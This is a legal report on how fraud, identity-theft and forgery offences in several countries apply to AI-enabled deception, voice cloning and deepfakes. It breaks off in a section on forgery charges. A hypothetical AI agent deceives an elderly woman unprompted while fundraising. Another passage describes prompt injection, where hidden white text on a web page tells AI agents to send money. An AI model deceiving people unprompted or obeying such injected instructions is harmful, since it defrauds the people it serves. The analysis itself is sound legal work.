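# How existing criminal offences apply to AI-enabled fraud, impersonation and harassment, and where they fail

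## How a criminal offence is built and how courts apply it to new technology

People have used generative AI, which produces text, images, speech and video on request, to defraud strangers, pose as someone else and harass people they know. Prosecutors have mostly relied on offences that predate these systems, such as fraud, forgery, stalking and the misuse of intimate images. A conviction depends on how the court applies the older wording to the new facts and on what the prosecution can prove.

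Existing offences are often easy to apply to new technology. In *Discussion Paper on Criminal Liability Related to AI systems*, written for the Council of Europe's committee on crime problems, Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez (2024) thought that existing law may well suffice where someone uses AI merely as a tool for an established crime such as theft. They saw more difficulty where AI causes harm in novel ways, such as through deepfakes (AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio or video that falsely appear to show a real person or event), and where harm arises although everyone acted in good faith.

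### The elements of an offence

Lawyers break an offence into elements, the facts that the prosecution must prove for a conviction. The elements are the defendant's conduct, its circumstances, any result that the offence requires, and the defendant's state of mind, known as the mental element. Depending on the offence, the mental element may be intent, knowledge, recklessness or negligence. If the prosecution fails to prove one of the elements, the court must acquit, however strong the evidence on the others.

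Suppose a man phones an 80-year-old woman using a voice clone, synthetic speech that sounds like a particular real person, in this case her grandson. Posing as the grandson, he says he has crashed a car and needs 10,000 dollars for bail, and she sends the money. Suppose also that the local fraud offence applies to anyone who knowingly makes a false statement to obtain property and thereby deceives another person into handing property over.

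| Element | Fact that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| A false statement | The caller presents himself as the grandson and invents the crash |
| A deceived person | The grandmother believes him |
| A transfer of property because of the deception | She sends 10,000 dollars that she would not have sent to a stranger |
| Mental element: knowledge of the falsehood and intent to obtain property | The caller knows that he is not the grandson, and he wants the money |

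Nothing in the table turns on the software. A gifted mimic who did the voice himself would be guilty on the same four facts.

If the caller wants only to frighten her and hangs up once she is crying, he has still lied and she has still believed him. But the property element fails because she has parted with nothing, and the intent to obtain fails because he never meant her to. Any crime he has committed is of another kind, perhaps harassment, which in many places requires repeated conduct.

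Suppose instead that the caller does want the money, but the real grandson is sitting in her kitchen when the telephone rings. She isn't deceived and sends nothing, so two elements of the offence are missing. The caller may still be guilty of an attempt. Some modern statutes also no longer require a deceived victim. Under England's Fraud Act 2006, a dishonest false statement is enough if the speaker intends to make a gain or cause a loss. The case is harder if the voice is used only to pass a bank's automated voice check, because many older fraud offences require a person to be deceived, and a machine has no beliefs.

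In the last variation, the caller is an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes a series of actions with little human direction. If its owner told it to defraud grandparents, the owner has used it as a tool and every element of the offence is still met. If the owner asked it only to raise money for a charity, and the agent invented the false grandson unprompted, the false statement still deceived a woman and caused a loss. But no person knew of the lie or intended it, so the mental element is missing. The agent cannot be prosecuted in the owner's place either. Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez consider present AI systems unsuitable for punishment, since they cannot perceive themselves as morally responsible or understand what retribution is. European human rights law also restricts convicting the owner without the mental element. In *Yasak v. Türkiye* (2026), Turkish courts had punished a man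 over his links to a religious movement that later counted as a terrorist organisation, without establishing that he knew of the change. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right not to suffer punishment without a mental link between person and offence.

### The legality principle

A judge who finds an element of the offence missing may not convict just because the defendant behaved as badly as a fraudster. Under the legality principle, a state may punish a person only under a law that clearly covered the conduct at the time. In Europe this follows from Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which a state may not suspend even in wartime. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024), a summary of case law by the court's registry, the article bars retroactive offences and bars courts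 from reading a criminal law broadly to the accused's disadvantage, for instance by analogy. Analogy here means punishing an act as theft because it resembles theft. The law must be clear enough that a person can tell from its wording, if necessary with the help of earlier judgments and a lawyer, which acts are punishable and with what penalty.

Civil-law countries, where a code is the main source of criminal law, treat the ban on analogy as a fixed limit on the judge. Germany's constitutional court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) set out this limit in *2 BvR 2273/06*, a case on the offence of leaving the scene of an accident. A court may not go beyond the possible meaning of the words as a person subject to the law would understand them, and only the legislature decides whether a gap stays open. *Widerstand gegen Vollstreckungsbeamte unter Einsatz eines Pkw als „Waffe“* (Koch and Wirth, 2009)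 discusses a 2008 decision in which the same court refused to count a car as a "weapon" under the provision on aggravated resistance to officers, against what had been the overwhelmingly prevailing view. The provision now also covers a "dangerous tool", and a case digest by the legal publisher Alpmann Schmidt (2026) treats a car as one while still denying that it is a weapon.

Common-law countries have a similar rule of interpretation, called strict construction in England and the rule of lenity in the United States. If a criminal statute is still ambiguous after a court has read it in context, the court adopts the reading that favours the defendant. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), for example, the US Supreme Court held that a statute on the transport of stolen motor vehicles did not cover a stolen aeroplane. Lenity is the weaker of the two protections because it applies only when a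 judge finds that ambiguity remains.

### Interpretation and extension

The legality principle allows courts to apply a statute's words to things its drafters did not know about. The European Court of Human Rights accepts that statutes are often somewhat vague, because the law has to keep pace with changing circumstances, and that judges will clarify them case by case. Their interpretation must be consistent with the essence of the offence, and the defendant must have been able to reasonably foresee it. A lack of comparable precedents is not decisive, so the first person charged with fraud over a cloned voice cannot escape liability on that ground alone.

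Courts have long disagreed about where interpretation ends and extension begins when they apply offences to new technology. Electricity is the textbook case. In *Strafbare Entziehung elektrischer Energie durch Aufladen eines Mobiltelefons?*, Brodowski (2010) recounts how the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest court, held that electric current is not a "thing" and so could not be stolen under the theft provision. The legislature responded with a special Act in April 1900, which survives as section 248c of the criminal code. Some scholars now call the section superfluous, arguing that electrons are matter and so a "thing" after all. Brodowski disagrees because the offender takes the use of energy, while the electrons themselves mostly shift back and forth and balance out. The Philippine Supreme Court (1911) reached the opposite conclusion to the Reichsgericht. It held that Ignacio Carlos,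 a customer in Manila, committed larceny when he drew current through a "jumper" that bypassed his meter.

In England's best-known example, Robert Schifreen and Stephen Gold used other people's customer numbers and passwords to enter Prestel, an information service that British Telecommunications ran over telephone lines. They did this between October 1984 and January 1985, mainly to demonstrate their skill as hackers. Unauthorised access to a computer was not then a crime in itself, so prosecutors charged them with forgery. Under the Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981, prosecutors had to prove that the two men had made a false "instrument", intending someone to accept it as genuine and act on it to a person's prejudice. The Act expressly treated inducing a machine to respond as equivalent to inducing a person. It defined an instrument to include discs, tapes, sound tracks and any "other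 device" that held "recorded or stored" information. A jury convicted both men on every count.

The Crown had to identify the false instrument. It chose the part of Prestel's memory that held the typed number and password while the computer checked them, after which the computer erased them. The Court of Appeal observed that this seemed to make the false instrument and the machine it was meant to deceive the same object. The House of Lords, in *Regina -v- Stephen William Gold, and Robert Jonathan Schifreen* (1988), decided the case on a narrower point. To record or store something ordinarily means to preserve it for an appreciable time for later retrieval, and the computer had held the passwords only for a moment. Lord Brandon saw no reason to regret the failure of what the Court of Appeal had called a "Procrustean attempt" to force the facts into an Act not designed for them. The Court of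 Appeal had left the legislature to decide whether to make such conduct a crime. Hansard (1988) records that, five days after the Lords' judgment, a minister told Parliament that the Home Secretary was awaiting a Law Commission report before reaching a conclusion. Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act in 1990.

Technological change can also work against the defendant. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of R.B. v. Italy* (2026) concerned the Italian offence of producing child sexual abuse material. Since 2000 Italian judges had required proof of a real risk that the material would spread. In 2018 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest criminal court, dropped the requirement. It reasoned that the legislation had changed and that the risk was now always present because everyone had a connected device. The applicant, who had acted between 2014 and 2016, faced six to twelve years in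 prison under the new reading. He argued that under the old one he was guilty at most of possession, which carried a maximum of three years. The European Court found no violation, because the text of the offence punished production without any further condition and the new reading applied it to a changed factual background.

That reasoning is open to doubt, because three of the seven judges dissented and Italy's Constitutional Court had concluded in 2024 that the 2018 change widened the offence. Still, the case differs from the Prestel case. The Italian judges removed a limit that earlier judges had added to a word that already covered the facts, whereas the English judges would have had to give "recorded or stored" a meaning it does not ordinarily have.

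### Technology-neutral and AI-specific offences

A technology-neutral offence, such as the invented fraud offence above, describes what a person does or causes, whatever tool they use. An AI-specific offence mentions AI, deepfakes or synthetic media in its definition.

Neutrality is a matter of degree, and drafters can aim for it and still fall short. The list in the 1981 Act was broad, ending with "other device" and extending to "mechanical, electronic or other means", but the verbs implied something like a tape. More general wording may not solve the problem, because a law can be too vague to be valid. The German lecture notes *Das Gesetzlichkeitsprinzip und verfassungsrechtliche Bezüge* say an offence must be abstract enough to cover every case that ought to be punished and concrete enough to exclude the rest. As an example of failure, they give an imaginary law against offending the common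 good in an intolerable manner.

AI-specific wording can give clearer notice, but the legislature must then define the technology. Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez propose borrowing the definition in the Council of Europe's AI convention, which covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That definition covers film recommendation software as well as voice-cloning software, so a drafter would also have to specify the harmful act or output. Whether technology-neutral law is enough remains disputed. Passing an AI-specific offence does not settle the dispute, because the European Court of Human Rights has held that a later and more detailed wording does not necessarily mean that the conduct was lawful before.

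### Four kinds of failure

When existing law disappoints a victim of AI-enabled crime, the reason may be any of four, and they call for different remedies.

A definition gap exists where the wording of an offence does not cover the conduct, as forgery did not cover the hacking of Prestel. Legislation can close the gap for future conduct.

A labelling gap exists when an offence applies but its name or penalty does not reflect the wrong. For example, a man who circulates a fake nude of a colleague might be convicted only of misusing a communications network. Labels matter to criminal lawyers even when they do not extend what the law covers. Ormerod and Laird (2018), in *Smith, Hogan, and Ormerod's Criminal Law*, see reason to keep forgery as a separate offence alongside newer fraud offences because the conduct is distinctive enough to deserve its own name. On penalties, Miró, in *Questionnaire*,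 a survey of national experts on AI and criminal codes, asks whether codes that grade liability by the damage done are out of date when AI lets one offender affect many more people.

A responsibility gap arises where no person had the mental element, as with the charity's agent that invented a grandson.

The remaining kind is a proof gap, where the elements of the offence apply but the prosecution cannot prove them or the police cannot reach the offender. This could happen if the man who called the grandmother used a disposable number from abroad. A new offence would do little to help her, because the existing one already covered what he did.

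### Criminal law, civil claims and platform regulation

Criminal law is one of several ways a legal system can respond to the same telephone call. In a prosecution, the state must prove its case to a high standard (beyond reasonable doubt in common-law countries), and the court can send the caller to prison. The grandmother could instead sue him for her 10,000 dollars, on a lower standard of proof. Platform regulation places duties on companies that host or carry harmful material, and a regulator enforces them, commonly with fines. This report is about criminal law, so civil claims and platform regulation matter here mainly where they cover conduct that criminal law does not.

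Conduct can be wrongful without being a crime. Brodowski examined the electricity offence because a German employer had dismissed a worker in 2009 for charging his phone at work, at a cost of perhaps 0.00014 euros. In his view, an employee who plugs a charger into a socket the employer provides for general use does not commit the offence, even if the employment contract forbids it. The employer may have remedies under civil or employment law, but a breach of contract alone does not meet the threshold for criminal law, which is a last resort.

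## Fraud offences and AI-enabled deception

To deceive someone is to use words or conduct to make them believe something false. Fraud offences link deception to money or other property, but they differ in when they apply. Some apply as soon as the offender tells the lie, and others only once someone has believed it and someone has lost property.

*Artificial Intelligence and Weaponized Illusions*, Eichner's 2024 article on charging deepfake fraud in the US federal courts, describes a March 2019 case in which fraudsters used AI-based software to imitate a voice. The chief executive of a British energy company took a call from someone who sounded like his boss at the German parent company, down to the slight accent and the melody of the voice. The caller asked him to send 220,000 euros to a Hungarian supplier within the hour, and he did. When the caller asked for a second payment later that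 day, the executive refused because a promised reimbursement had not arrived and the call came from an Austrian number. By then the first payment was already on its way through Hungary to Mexico and elsewhere.

### Three models of fraud

Under section 263 of the German criminal code, the prosecution must prove a chain of events: the offender deceives someone about a fact, that person falls into error and therefore parts with property, and a loss follows. The offender must also act intentionally and aim at an unlawful gain. The first request for money completes the chain even though the executive believed the lie and the company bore the loss, because he had authority over its funds. The second request is only an attempt because the executive did not fall into error.

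Under section 2 of England's Fraud Act 2006, both requests are complete offences. The prosecution must prove that the defendant dishonestly made a false representation, knew that it was or might be untrue or misleading, and intended to make a gain or to cause a loss or a risk of loss. The representation may be implied, so a caller who speaks in the boss's voice can commit the offence without giving the boss's name.

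The US wire fraud statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1343, applies to anyone who devises a scheme to obtain money or property by false pretences and sends a communication across state or national borders to carry it out. The falsehood must be material, meaning capable of influencing the decision of the person or entity addressed. The Supreme Court confirmed that requirement in *Neder v. United States* (1999), but also said that the prosecution need not prove that a victim relied on the falsehood or suffered damage. Each call made to carry out the scheme can support a separate charge.

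Germany has a further offence, computer fraud under section 263a, for cases in which the offender manipulates data processing instead of a person.

| | US wire fraud | Fraud Act 2006, s 2 | German s 263 | German s 263a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Scheme using a material falsehood, plus an interstate or foreign wire | False representation | Deception about a fact | Influencing the result of data processing, for example with false data |
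| Must a person believe the lie? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Must someone lose property? | No, but the scheme must aim at property | No, but the defendant must intend a gain, a loss or a risk of loss | Yes | Yes |
| Mental element | Specific intent to defraud | Dishonesty, knowledge and the intent above | Intent, with the aim of unlawful gain | Intent, with the aim of unlawful gain |
| Usual maximum sentence | 20 years | 10 years | 5 years | 5 years |

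### Why the tool rarely matters

Apart from computer fraud, these offences are technology-neutral. Section 1343, which dates from 1952, lists "writings, signs, signals, pictures, or sounds", and a synthetic voice is a sound in the ordinary meaning of the word. The prosecution does not have to prove that the voice was synthetic. The energy company's insurer said that the caller had used AI, but a court could convict the caller without deciding whether the insurer was right.

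Hong Kong officials reason in the same way. In the Hong Kong government's *LCQ11*, a July 2026 written answer to a legislator, the technology secretary described AI as one of the means of committing blackmail, not a separate category of crime, so the police do not count blackmail cases involving AI. They have, however, counted deepfake frauds since 2023, according to the government's *LCQ9*, an answer from June 2024.

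Eichner's charging method starts from the same premise. He reduces deepfake fraud to a model scenario, in which a fraudster imitates someone the victim knows and so persuades the victim to send money electronically. He recommends charging wire fraud together with aggravated identity theft, which adds a mandatory two years in prison. For wire fraud, the prosecutor has to establish four elements:

1. **A scheme to defraud.** The plan to use the deepfake to get the victim's money is the scheme.
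2. **A material falsehood.** The fraudster chose to imitate this particular person because the victim trusts them, so the false identity is capable of influencing the decision to pay.
3. **A wire communication.** The defendant must have sent a signal, picture or sound across a state or national border, or caused someone to send it, in order to carry out the scheme. Eichner considers this potentially the more complicated element.
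4. **Specific intent to defraud.** Confessions are rare, but a jury may infer intent from the scheme itself. A deepfake that copies the victim's boss and asks for a transfer has few innocent explanations.

Eichner prefers the wire fraud offence to those of money laundering and identity fraud because wire fraud has simpler elements and extends easily to conspiracies. He concludes that Congress does not need to create a new offence, although he would raise the recommended sentence for frauds that use deepfakes.

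His argument is persuasive for the scenario he chose, which has a human victim, a false identity and a transfer of money. It depends on those features, and cases that lack one of them are harder.

### The Arup video call

The best-known deepfake fraud fits his model closely. In January 2024 an employee in Hong Kong received an email, apparently from the chief financial officer at the company's UK head office, with an invitation to a group video conference about confidential transactions. The employee then authorised transfers to five local bank accounts, and the company lost about HK$200 million. The South China Morning Post reported the sum as US$25.6 million and said the engineering firm Arup had confirmed it was the victim.

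The police believed that the fraudsters had made the video in advance from public clips of the officer's image and voice, a simpler method than many retellings suggest. Nobody in the meeting could answer the employee, so the fraudsters ended it on a pretext and sent the remaining instructions by text message. In May 2024, another fraudster used altered video in the same way during a call of nearly 30 minutes and obtained almost HK$4 million from a trading company.

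Hong Kong's statutory fraud offence, section 16A of the Theft Ordinance, covers this conduct without difficulty. The prosecution must prove that the defendant, by deceit and with intent to defraud, induced another person to act in a way that benefited someone else or caused prejudice. The deceit need not be the sole or main inducement, so a court would not have to decide how much the video persuaded the employee compared with the emails and text messages.

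A proof gap has kept any court from applying it. Almost two years after the fraud, the perpetrators remained unidentified and the police had announced no arrests, according to the London law firm Saunders.

### AI-generated songs and automated listeners

*United States v. Smith* ended in a conviction. Between 2017 and 2024, Michael Smith, of Cornelius, North Carolina, put hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs on music streaming platforms and used automated programs to play them billions of times, according to Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*. *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (Compton, 2026) reports that he ran up to 10,000 bot accounts at once. Platforms generally divide a pool of royalties in proportion to plays, so the money Smith collected came out of other musicians' shares.

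Smith pleaded guilty on 19 March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64. The count carried a maximum of five years, a quarter of the maximum for wire fraud itself. Cooke (2026) reports in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* that prosecutors had pushed for closer to four years. Judge John G. Koeltl sentenced Smith to 18 months on 6 October 2026.

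The US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026) presents the case as the department's first criminal charge over streaming fraud assisted by "super intelligence", its term here for AI. US Attorney Jamie McDonald said that Smith had flooded the platforms with bots in place of consumers and "fake songs in the place of creativity". The bots mattered more to the offence than the songs, because Smith's falsehood was that people had listened. He would have committed the same fraud if he had recorded every song himself and played them with the same bots. A musician who uploads AI-generated songs and waits for real listeners makes no false claim about plays.

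AI supplied the large number of songs. The 2024 indictment alleged that Smith spread the automated plays over thousands of songs so that no single song would attract the platforms' attention. The large catalogue made the fraud harder to detect, which allowed it to grow, but did not change what the prosecution had to prove.

### Deceiving a machine

Smith's bots sent plays to automated counting systems, so no employee had to believe that any particular listener was real. Because he pleaded guilty, no judge had to decide whether that matters under section 1343. It probably does not. Materiality depends on whether a falsehood could influence a person or entity, and a streaming company is an entity that uses its counting system to decide what to pay. Under *Neder*, prosecutors also do not have to show that anyone relied on the lie.

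The point matters more where a synthetic face or voice has to pass an automated identity check. In Hong Kong's first detected case of AI face-swapping, a group used stolen identity cards to apply for loans online between September 2022 and July 2023. The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK200000 using deepfake face swap program* reports that they used a face-swapping program when a lender required facial recognition. They made up to 90 applications to 20 lenders, and four succeeded, for a total of HK$200,000. The police eventually arrested nine people on suspicion of conspiracy to defraud.

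A newspaper report reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *8 arrested over running Hong Kong scam ring* (2025) describes a later group that had more success. The group made 44 applications for bank accounts, using at least 21 identity cards that their owners had reported lost, and 30 of the applications passed the banks' online checks. In half of those 30, the group had used AI to merge a member's face with the cardholder's. In the other half, it had replaced the photograph on the card with the member's own, so a law limited to synthetic faces would not have covered them. The police arrested eight people for conspiracy to defraud and money laundering.

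In *Holmes v Governor of Brixton Prison* (2004), the English High Court accepted the prevailing opinion that a machine could not be deceived. Parliament removed this difficulty in section 2(5) of the Fraud Act 2006, which allows a person to make a representation by submitting it to a system designed to receive, convey or respond to communications, "with or without human intervention". An applicant who uploads a merged face to obtain a loan therefore commits the offence before the software begins its check.

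Germany had closed the same gap in 1986 by adding section 263a. As with electricity, the legislature created a separate offence so that judges would not have to stretch an old one. The courts have kept the new offence close to ordinary fraud. They decide whether someone has used data without authorisation by asking whether the same act would have deceived a person in the computer's place. In a 2001 case on cash machines, the Federal Court of Justice imagined a bank employee who considers only what the machine checks. A merged face easily meets this test, since an employee comparing it with the identity card would also have accepted it. The prosecution must still prove a loss, which would normally arise when the bank pays out a loan, not when it opens an empty account.

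Theft can sometimes apply where fraud offences do not. In *Kennison v Daire* (1986), a man who had closed his bank account used his old card to take 200 dollars from an offline cash machine. The High Court of Australia upheld his conviction for larceny because the bank had not consented to the machine paying a person without an account. This reasoning works for banknotes but less well for an electronic transfer, in which the offender takes no physical object.

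Hong Kong's statutory fraud offence requires inducing "another person", so it is open to argument whether it applies when only software examined the face. Conspiracy to defraud, the offence for which the police arrested both groups, avoids this problem. In *Scott v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1975), the House of Lords held that this common-law offence does not require deceit. It is enough that two or more people agree to deprive someone dishonestly of property. The offence carries up to 14 years in prison in Hong Kong, but a person acting alone cannot commit it.

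### Deceiving the victim's own AI agent

Suppose a woman gives an AI agent access to her bank account and tells it to pay her household bills. A fraudster emails a false invoice and the agent pays it. If the agent had asked her to approve the payment and she had agreed, she would have believed the invoice herself and the case would be ordinary fraud. If she never saw the invoice, only the agent processed the false information.

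The rules for machines seem to cover this case, although their drafters had simpler systems in mind. An agent that reads email is a system designed to receive and respond to communications, so section 2(5) of the Fraud Act applies to the invoice. Under German law, the fraudster has caused a loss by using false data to influence the result of data processing. Under the US statute, he has devised a scheme to take the woman's money with a material falsehood. A court would not need to decide whether an AI agent can hold beliefs to apply any of these laws.

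Fraud offences are harder to apply to hidden instructions. Suppose a fraudster publishes a web page with white text on a white background, instructing any AI agent that reads it to send 500 dollars to a certain account. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If the text is written as if it came from the agent's owner, it is a false statement about who is speaking. If it only reads "send 500 dollars to this account", it is a command, which is neither true nor false. A prosecutor in England or the United States would then have to argue that the command implies something false, for example that the sender has authority to give it.

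That argument is reasonable, but a defendant could reply that it turns every unwanted command into a lie. The last alternative of section 263a in German law is more direct, since it covers any other unauthorised influence on the course of data processing. Even there, the comparison with a human employee is awkward. A person reading the page would have missed the white text or ignored it, and so would not have made the agent's mistake. If courts insist on the comparison, they may have to acquit in a case that the words of the section appear to cover.

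Prosecutors could also use computer misuse offences, which punish unauthorised interference with a computer and do not require a false statement. Existing offences therefore probably cover most attacks on AI agents, with fraud applying more securely to false invoices than to commands that contain no false statement.

### Deception that seeks no money or property

All three models protect property. If the offender wants something else, fraud law usually does not apply, however elaborate the deception.

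New Jersey officials closed traffic lanes leading to a bridge to punish a mayor who would not support the governor, and claimed they were conducting a traffic study. In *Kelly v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned their wire fraud convictions because, although they had lied and abused their power, the object of their scheme was not to obtain money or property. The Fraud Act has the same limit, because section 5 defines gain and loss in terms of money or other property.

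A cloned voice can serve such purposes too. Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, the political consultant Steve Kramer arranged automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged Democrats from voting in it. The deception was as plain as in the energy company case, but the calls did not ask voters for money, so state prosecutors had to look for an offence that protects elections. They charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, and a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

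Fraud offences may not cover deception used to obtain information, because courts differ on whether information is property. Suppose an offender uses a cloned voice to persuade an employee to read out a secret formula. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), the US Supreme Court treated a newspaper's confidential business information as property under the wire fraud statute, so that offence could apply. An English court took a narrower view in *Oxford v Moss* (1979), holding that the information in an examination paper that a student had read in advance was not property that could be stolen. An English prosecutor could still rely on the Fraud Act if the offender meant to sell the formula, because the offender would then intend to gain money.

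Deception can also bring in money while leaving the payer no worse off. For example, a man might use a face-swapping program to pass a remote job interview as someone else and then do the work well. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that obtaining money through a material lie can be wire fraud even if the person didn't intend to cause a net economic loss. On that reasoning, obtaining the salary is enough. In England, his intent to gain a salary by a false representation would also count towards fraud, but the prosecution must prove that he was dishonest. German courts would ask whether the work was worth what the employer paid. If it was, there may be no loss and therefore no fraud.

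Legislatures have left these gaps in the definitions open because a general offence of deceiving people would cover a great deal of ordinary lying. The property requirement keeps such lies out of the criminal courts, but it also excludes some serious deceptions that cost their victims no money.

### Who ends up in court

Existing fraud offences apply well to AI-enabled deception aimed at money, because they depend on the lie and its purpose, not on how the offender produced it. Convictions depend much more on whether the police can find a defendant.

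The Hong Kong Department of Justice's *Prosecutions Hong Kong 2025* describes two cases of conspiracy to defraud that make a useful comparison with Arup. Both involved technical tools, though not deepfakes. In the first local case of its kind, So Wai-yin drove around with a false mobile phone base station that sent nearby phones fake messages from a payment service. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to defraud and a radio licensing offence, and received 15 months in total. In the other case, three defendants aged 17 or 18 at the time were convicted after sending fake courier messages through a bank of modems, and the one with the most serious role received two years and four months. The novelty of the equipment did not prevent conviction. However, the police had caught So with the phone that controlled the base station, whereas the people behind the Arup video could have been anywhere.

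When the police make arrests, many of the suspects may have had little to do with the deepfake. In October 2025 the South China Morning Post reported 22 arrests over a group that used AI-merged faces to pass identity checks and moved more than HK$190 million. Fifteen of those arrested were stooges who held the accounts that received the money. Eichner's inference of intent holds for whoever made or ordered the deepfake, but it is much weaker for someone who lent out a bank account and never saw the false face. The prosecution therefore needs other evidence of what that person knew.

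## Impersonation, identity theft and forgery with cloned voices and faces

Fraud law protects money and other property, so it is little help when someone clones a voice to influence an election, damage a reputation or make a joke. Prosecutors have turned instead to three older groups of offences: impersonation, which covers pretending to be someone else; identity theft, which covers misusing data that identify a person; and forgery, which covers making a false document.

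One offender can commit impersonation, identity theft and forgery. A caller who uses a cloned voice to pose as someone's grandson is impersonating him. If the caller also plays the cloned voice to the automated check at the grandson's bank, he is misusing something that identifies the grandson, which is identity theft. If he then sends the bank a letter with the grandson's forged signature, he is committing forgery. False depiction, such as posting a fake recording online in which the grandson seems to insult his employer, fits none of these three groups well. The person who posts it does not claim to be the grandson, and listeners take him for someone passing on a genuine recording.

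### Voice prints and US identity theft law

Eichner recommends charging aggravated identity theft, under 18 U.S.C. § 1028A, alongside wire fraud. The statute applies to a person who knowingly uses another person's "means of identification" without lawful authority during and in relation to certain felonies.

Section 1028(d)(7) defines a means of identification as any name or number that may be used to identify a specific individual, and its examples include "unique biometric data, such as fingerprint, voice print, retina or iris image". A voice print is the set of measurements a recognition system uses to tell one speaker from another. A voice clone is a sound, and whether it counts as a means of identification may depend on whether it is played to a person or a recognition system.

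When a fraudster plays a clone to a bank's voice check, the software measures the sound and matches the measurements to those it holds for the customer. The fraudster has used the customer's voice print, much as someone with a silicone copy of a fingerprint uses the fingerprint. When the fraudster plays the clone to a person, such as a grandmother, no software measures the voice. A prosecutor could instead rely on the words that end the same item, "other unique physical representation". The defence could answer that every example must still be a "name or number", and could also invoke the rule of lenity. In *United States v. Blixt* (2008), a federal appeals court brought forged signatures within the definition by treating a signature as a form of name. That reasoning is harder to extend to a voice.

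The point will not matter in most frauds, because the caller also gives the name of the person he is imitating, and names are the first item on the list. But it could decide a case in which he says only "Grandma, it's me".

The means of identification must also belong to a real person, and under *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009) the defendant must know that it does. Someone who clones a voice from recordings of its owner plainly knows this, unlike a person who generates an imaginary face that happens to resemble a stranger.

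A fraud that uses a real person's name is not always identity theft. *Dubin v. United States* (2023) concerned a psychology practice in Texas that overcharged Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. David Dubin, who helped run the practice, had overstated the qualifications of the employee who tested a patient. Because the bill included the patient's Medicaid number, prosecutors added a charge of aggravated identity theft. The Supreme Court threw out the identity theft conviction because Dubin had lied about the service, not about the patient's identity. It held that the use of the means of identification must be "at the crux" of what makes the conduct criminal. In a fraud case, the defendant must use it deceptively, usually by lying about who is involved.

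A fraudster who uses a cloned voice on the phone easily meets this test, because the lie is about who is speaking. The result would probably differ if a gang built a pleasant synthetic voice from recordings of a stranger and used it to sell worthless investments under an invented name. False claims about the investments, not the stranger's identity, would deceive the buyers. Justice Gorsuch agreed that Dubin's conviction could not stand, but doubted that the Court's test gave people fair notice of what the statute covers.

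Section 1028A also requires an underlying felony from its own list, which includes wire fraud but no state election offences. Section 1028(a)(7) is broader and carries lighter penalties, covering the use of a means of identification in connection with any federal crime or state felony. Neither provision makes it a crime simply to speak in another person's voice.

### Ireland and England

Ireland has no stand-alone identity theft offence. Prosecutors charge what the offender did with the identity, usually as deception or forgery under the Criminal Justice (Theft and Fraud Offences) Act 2001. A 2017 Act on attacks against information systems allows a heavier sentence where the offender misused someone's personal data to gain a third party's trust, but only for certain computer offences.

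England has no such offence either. The Identity Documents Act 2010 covers passports, driving licences and similar documents, so it does not apply to a voice. Section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018 punishes obtaining personal data without the consent of the organisation that controls them, but it carries only a fine and is poorly suited to cases where someone clones a voice from public interviews.

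The false communications offence in section 179 of the Online Safety Act 2023 comes closer. A person commits it if, without reasonable excuse, they send a message conveying information they know to be false and intend it to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm to a likely audience. A man who clones a grandson's voice only to frighten the grandmother would probably commit this offence. However, the offence protects only the likely audience, so it covers the grandson only if he is part of that audience and the sender meant to harm him.

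### Whether a recording can be a forged document

Forgery law developed around writing. In *R v Closs* (1858), an English court held that a dealer who sold a copy of a painting with the artist John Linnell's name on it had not committed forgery, because forgery had to concern a document or writing. A forged document must also be false about its own origin. A letter full of lies is not a forgery if the person who appears to have written it did write it.

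Section 170.00 of New York's Penal Law defines "written instrument" broadly enough to include computer data, provided that they contain "written or printed matter or the equivalent thereof" and convey information that could be used to someone's advantage or disadvantage. A person falsely makes an instrument if it purports to come from someone who did not make or authorise it. In *People v. Golb* (2014), New York's highest court upheld forgery convictions against a man who had sent emails in the names of real scholars during a dispute about the Dead Sea Scrolls. Federal courts later overturned some of his convictions, but not on the ground that an email cannot be a written instrument. It is less certain that a sound file qualifies, because the prosecution would have to persuade a court that recorded speech is equivalent to writing.

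German law is narrower. Section 267 of the criminal code, on forgery, defines a document as a lasting human declaration that shows who issued it and is meant and suited to prove something in legal dealings. On the prevailing view, it must also be readable by eye, which excludes sound recordings. Section 269, which the legislature added at the same time as the computer fraud offence, covers data that matter as evidence. The court must decide whether the stored data would be a false document if someone could perceive them.

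A voice message in which a managing director's cloned voice orders a payment contains a declaration and appears to come from an identifiable person, and the employee will rely on it as authority to pay. But the employee hears the message rather than seeing it, so it is arguable whether section 269 applies. One argument is that the section doesn't require anything visible, since nobody can see stored data anyway. The opposing argument is that the imagined document must meet every requirement of section 267, which a sound never will. In practice, a German prosecutor could also charge fraud.

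A fabricated video of the same director drunk at a party contains no declaration by him and does not purport to come from him. Both sections also require an intention to deceive in legal dealings, so they do not cover a fake made only to humiliate him.

England's Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981 expressly covers sound tracks, and a saved voice message is "recorded or stored" in a way that the Prestel passwords were not. But under section 10, the prejudice the forger intends must mostly be either financial harm or harm that involves someone accepting the instrument in the course of a duty. A fake recording meant to get a man dismissed could qualify, because he would lose the opportunity to earn his salary, but one meant only to embarrass him would not.

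### Forgery charges over campaign posts

Prosecutors in Queens, New York, have applied forgery law to political posts. According to ABC News' *New York City Council candidate is accused of forgery over AI-generated posts* (2026), police arrested Jonathan Rinaldi in June 2026 over material posted during his unsuccessful 2025 council campaign. He is charged with third-degree forgery and possession of forged instruments, and faces up to two years in prison if convicted.

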